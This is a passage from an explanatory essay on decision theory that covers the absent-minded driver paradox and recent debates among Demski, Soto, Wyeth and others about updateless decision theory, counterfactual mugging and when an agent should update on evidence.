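(1 − p) × 1 + p(1 − p) × 0 + p² × 2 = 1 − p + 2p²

The driver's expected payoff is 1 if he always exits and 2 if he always continues. It is lowest, at 0.875, when he continues with probability p = 1/4, but CDT with SIA gives him no reason to abandon even this plan. By SIA, he is at the first exit with probability 0.8 and at the second with probability 0.2. Exiting gives him 1 at the first exit and 0 at the second, so its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Continuing is worth 0.5 at the first exit, because he then has a one-in-four chance of getting 2, and 2 at the second. Its expected value is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, so he is indifferent between exiting and continuing.

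An EDT driver with SSA treats his choice of p as evidence about what he does at both exits. The shares of each history add up to its full probability, so he maximises 1 − p + 2p² and always continues. But this method coordinates only choices that follow the same observation. Dai pointed out that UDT can probably also coordinate some choices that follow different observations, although other cases seem to need a later version that selects the whole policy at once. He concluded that UDT was the strongest of the three and CDT with SIA the weakest.

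Demski added the correction to *CDT=EDT=UDT*. He later wrote at the top of the post that he no longer endorsed its proposed direction, but still stood by most of its specific observations and would be excited if someone found a version that worked.

### When to stop trusting the prior

By 2020, Demski was again relying on updateless reasoning to handle the hardest problems. But updateless decision theory requires a fixed prior, while a logical inductor's beliefs keep changing as it computes. Demski and others have since focused on which information an updateless agent should use, and when.

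Martín Soto, who worked on this with Demski, argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that there is no universal answer. Suppose two players can each make a demand or yield. If only one makes a demand, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both yield, they get 2 each, and if both make demands, they get nothing. If an updateless player thinks there is an 80% chance that its opponent will yield to a firm commitment, it expects 2.4 from committing at once. If it waits to see what its opponent does, the opponent can commit first and leave it with 1. If both players reason this way, both commit and get nothing.

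Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because learning is just responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn whatever it likes. It still has to decide in advance whether its actions should depend on what it learns, and agents with different priors may make incompatible decisions. Another commenter proposed updating on the results of calculations but not on observations, so that thinking would never put an agent at a disadvantage. Such an agent would lose some value in versions of counterfactual mugging that use a digit of π instead of a coin. Soto doubted that every other agent would adopt the same rule.

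The commenters also disagreed about what dynamic consistency means. Philosophers call an agent *sophisticated* if it plans by predicting its own later choices. Such an agent refuses to pay the mugger, but it never makes a plan that it later abandons, so philosophers count it as consistent. Dai suggested testing instead whether an agent would keep its decision theory if it could rewrite itself. The sophisticated agent seems to fail this test, because before the toss it would want to become an agent that pays.

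Updateless agents have a problem of their own, which Demski describes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). After the agent pays the mugger, the mugger comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, she would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. The prior still gives heads and tails equal weight, so a UDT agent keeps paying forever, even though it knows the coin landed tails.

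A UDT agent can also fail to do what its designers expect. Suppose its prior assigns 50% probability to Earth and 50% to a world of lizards who reward any agent whose policy is to refuse such muggings. If the lizards' reward were worth more than $4,950, the agent would never pay the mugger on Earth, even though it can see that it isn't in the lizards' world. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar situations, and a broad prior will contain many strange possibilities like this one.

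Demski considers a principle he calls *Eventual Learning*. At any time, the agent follows the policy that looks best given only its evidence up to some earlier cut-off. The cut-off keeps moving forward, so the agent eventually updates on each piece of evidence. It therefore stops paying for the old toss, but it could still learn to pay muggers who toss a new coin each time. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

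An imaginary critic in the post objects that UDT departs from the locally best action only for a good reason. Demski replies that a reason according to the prior need not be a good reason, because we are still working out which prior we ought to endorse. This reply is sensible, but it has a drawback for a subjective theory because, as Demski acknowledges, it requires a standard for judging probabilities that goes beyond accuracy.

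He also pointed out that many supporters of UDT assumed its agents would leave their own decision theory unchanged, but nobody had proved this. The tiling results of Demski and colleagues came a year later.

*Geometric UDT* (2025) makes a more concrete proposal. Demski divides the prior into hypotheses that bargain with one another. A hypothesis's gain from a policy is how much better it does than if the agent simply updated on its evidence, and the agent picks the policy that maximises the product of these gains. Suppose heads and tails are separate hypotheses. In a single counterfactual mugging, the tails hypothesis would only lose $100 by paying, so it has no reason to agree. But if each hypothesis could give up $100 to earn the other $10,000, both would gain $9,900, and the agent would pay whichever way the coin landed.

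In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, Cole Wyeth argues for more updating. A capable agent might well choose to stop updating for future decisions, but Wyeth sees no strong reason for it to ignore what it already knows. Wyeth therefore thinks builders should let an agent keep updating until it knows at least as much as they do, because otherwise it may make sacrifices for worlds they already know don't exist. Wyeth advises people who want to adopt UDT themselves to start from recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know now.

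In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski defends UDT while leaving room for some updating. He argues that a decision problem must specify what would happen to an agent using any given method of choosing, as well as the agent's beliefs and options at one moment. We can then check whether the beliefs the problem assigns to an agent would be accurate for an agent that chooses that way. The smoking lesion problem fails this check for CDT because the correlation would disappear if everyone followed CDT, so Demski thinks we shouldn't criticise CDT for its behaviour there. Transparent Newcomb can accommodate any method of choosing, even though the predictor shows some simulated agents money that isn't there.

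Whether UDT or updating does better depends on what counts as accurate beliefs. An earlier copy of *Coherent Care* requires an agent's beliefs to match the true probabilities given its observation, even if the observation is part of a simulation. If we judge agents by their average results in problems that meet this standard, UDT does best in each of them. A stricter standard, which requires agents to have accurate beliefs about whether they are in a simulation, favours agents that update, much as Demski's 2019 proposal did. Demski finds the looser standard more general but says he could be persuaded that the two are equivalent. A commenter with the opposite intuition about the examples thought that a smoker with the lesion might still be able to resist the urge to smoke, but that nobody could take both full boxes in front of a perfect and honest predictor.

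The philosopher Will MacAskill has suggested that the two sides are answering different questions, because the best kind of person to be may not always take the best action. Demski rejects this compromise. He thinks of an agent as many decisions with a common purpose, and argues that good advice shouldn't make those decisions work against one another. But he allows that an agent might care only about the world it turns out to be in, in which case it could refuse the mugger without acting against its purpose. He admits he hasn't fully worked out this idea.

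He also concedes that UDT has a real drawback. EDT needs only the agent's current beliefs, and CDT needs those plus causal information. UDT also needs a prior, and it is unclear what an actual agent's prior is or which mathematical facts it should include. His summary of *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, recommends "some changes in probabilities, without fully updating on evidence", but doesn't specify which ones.
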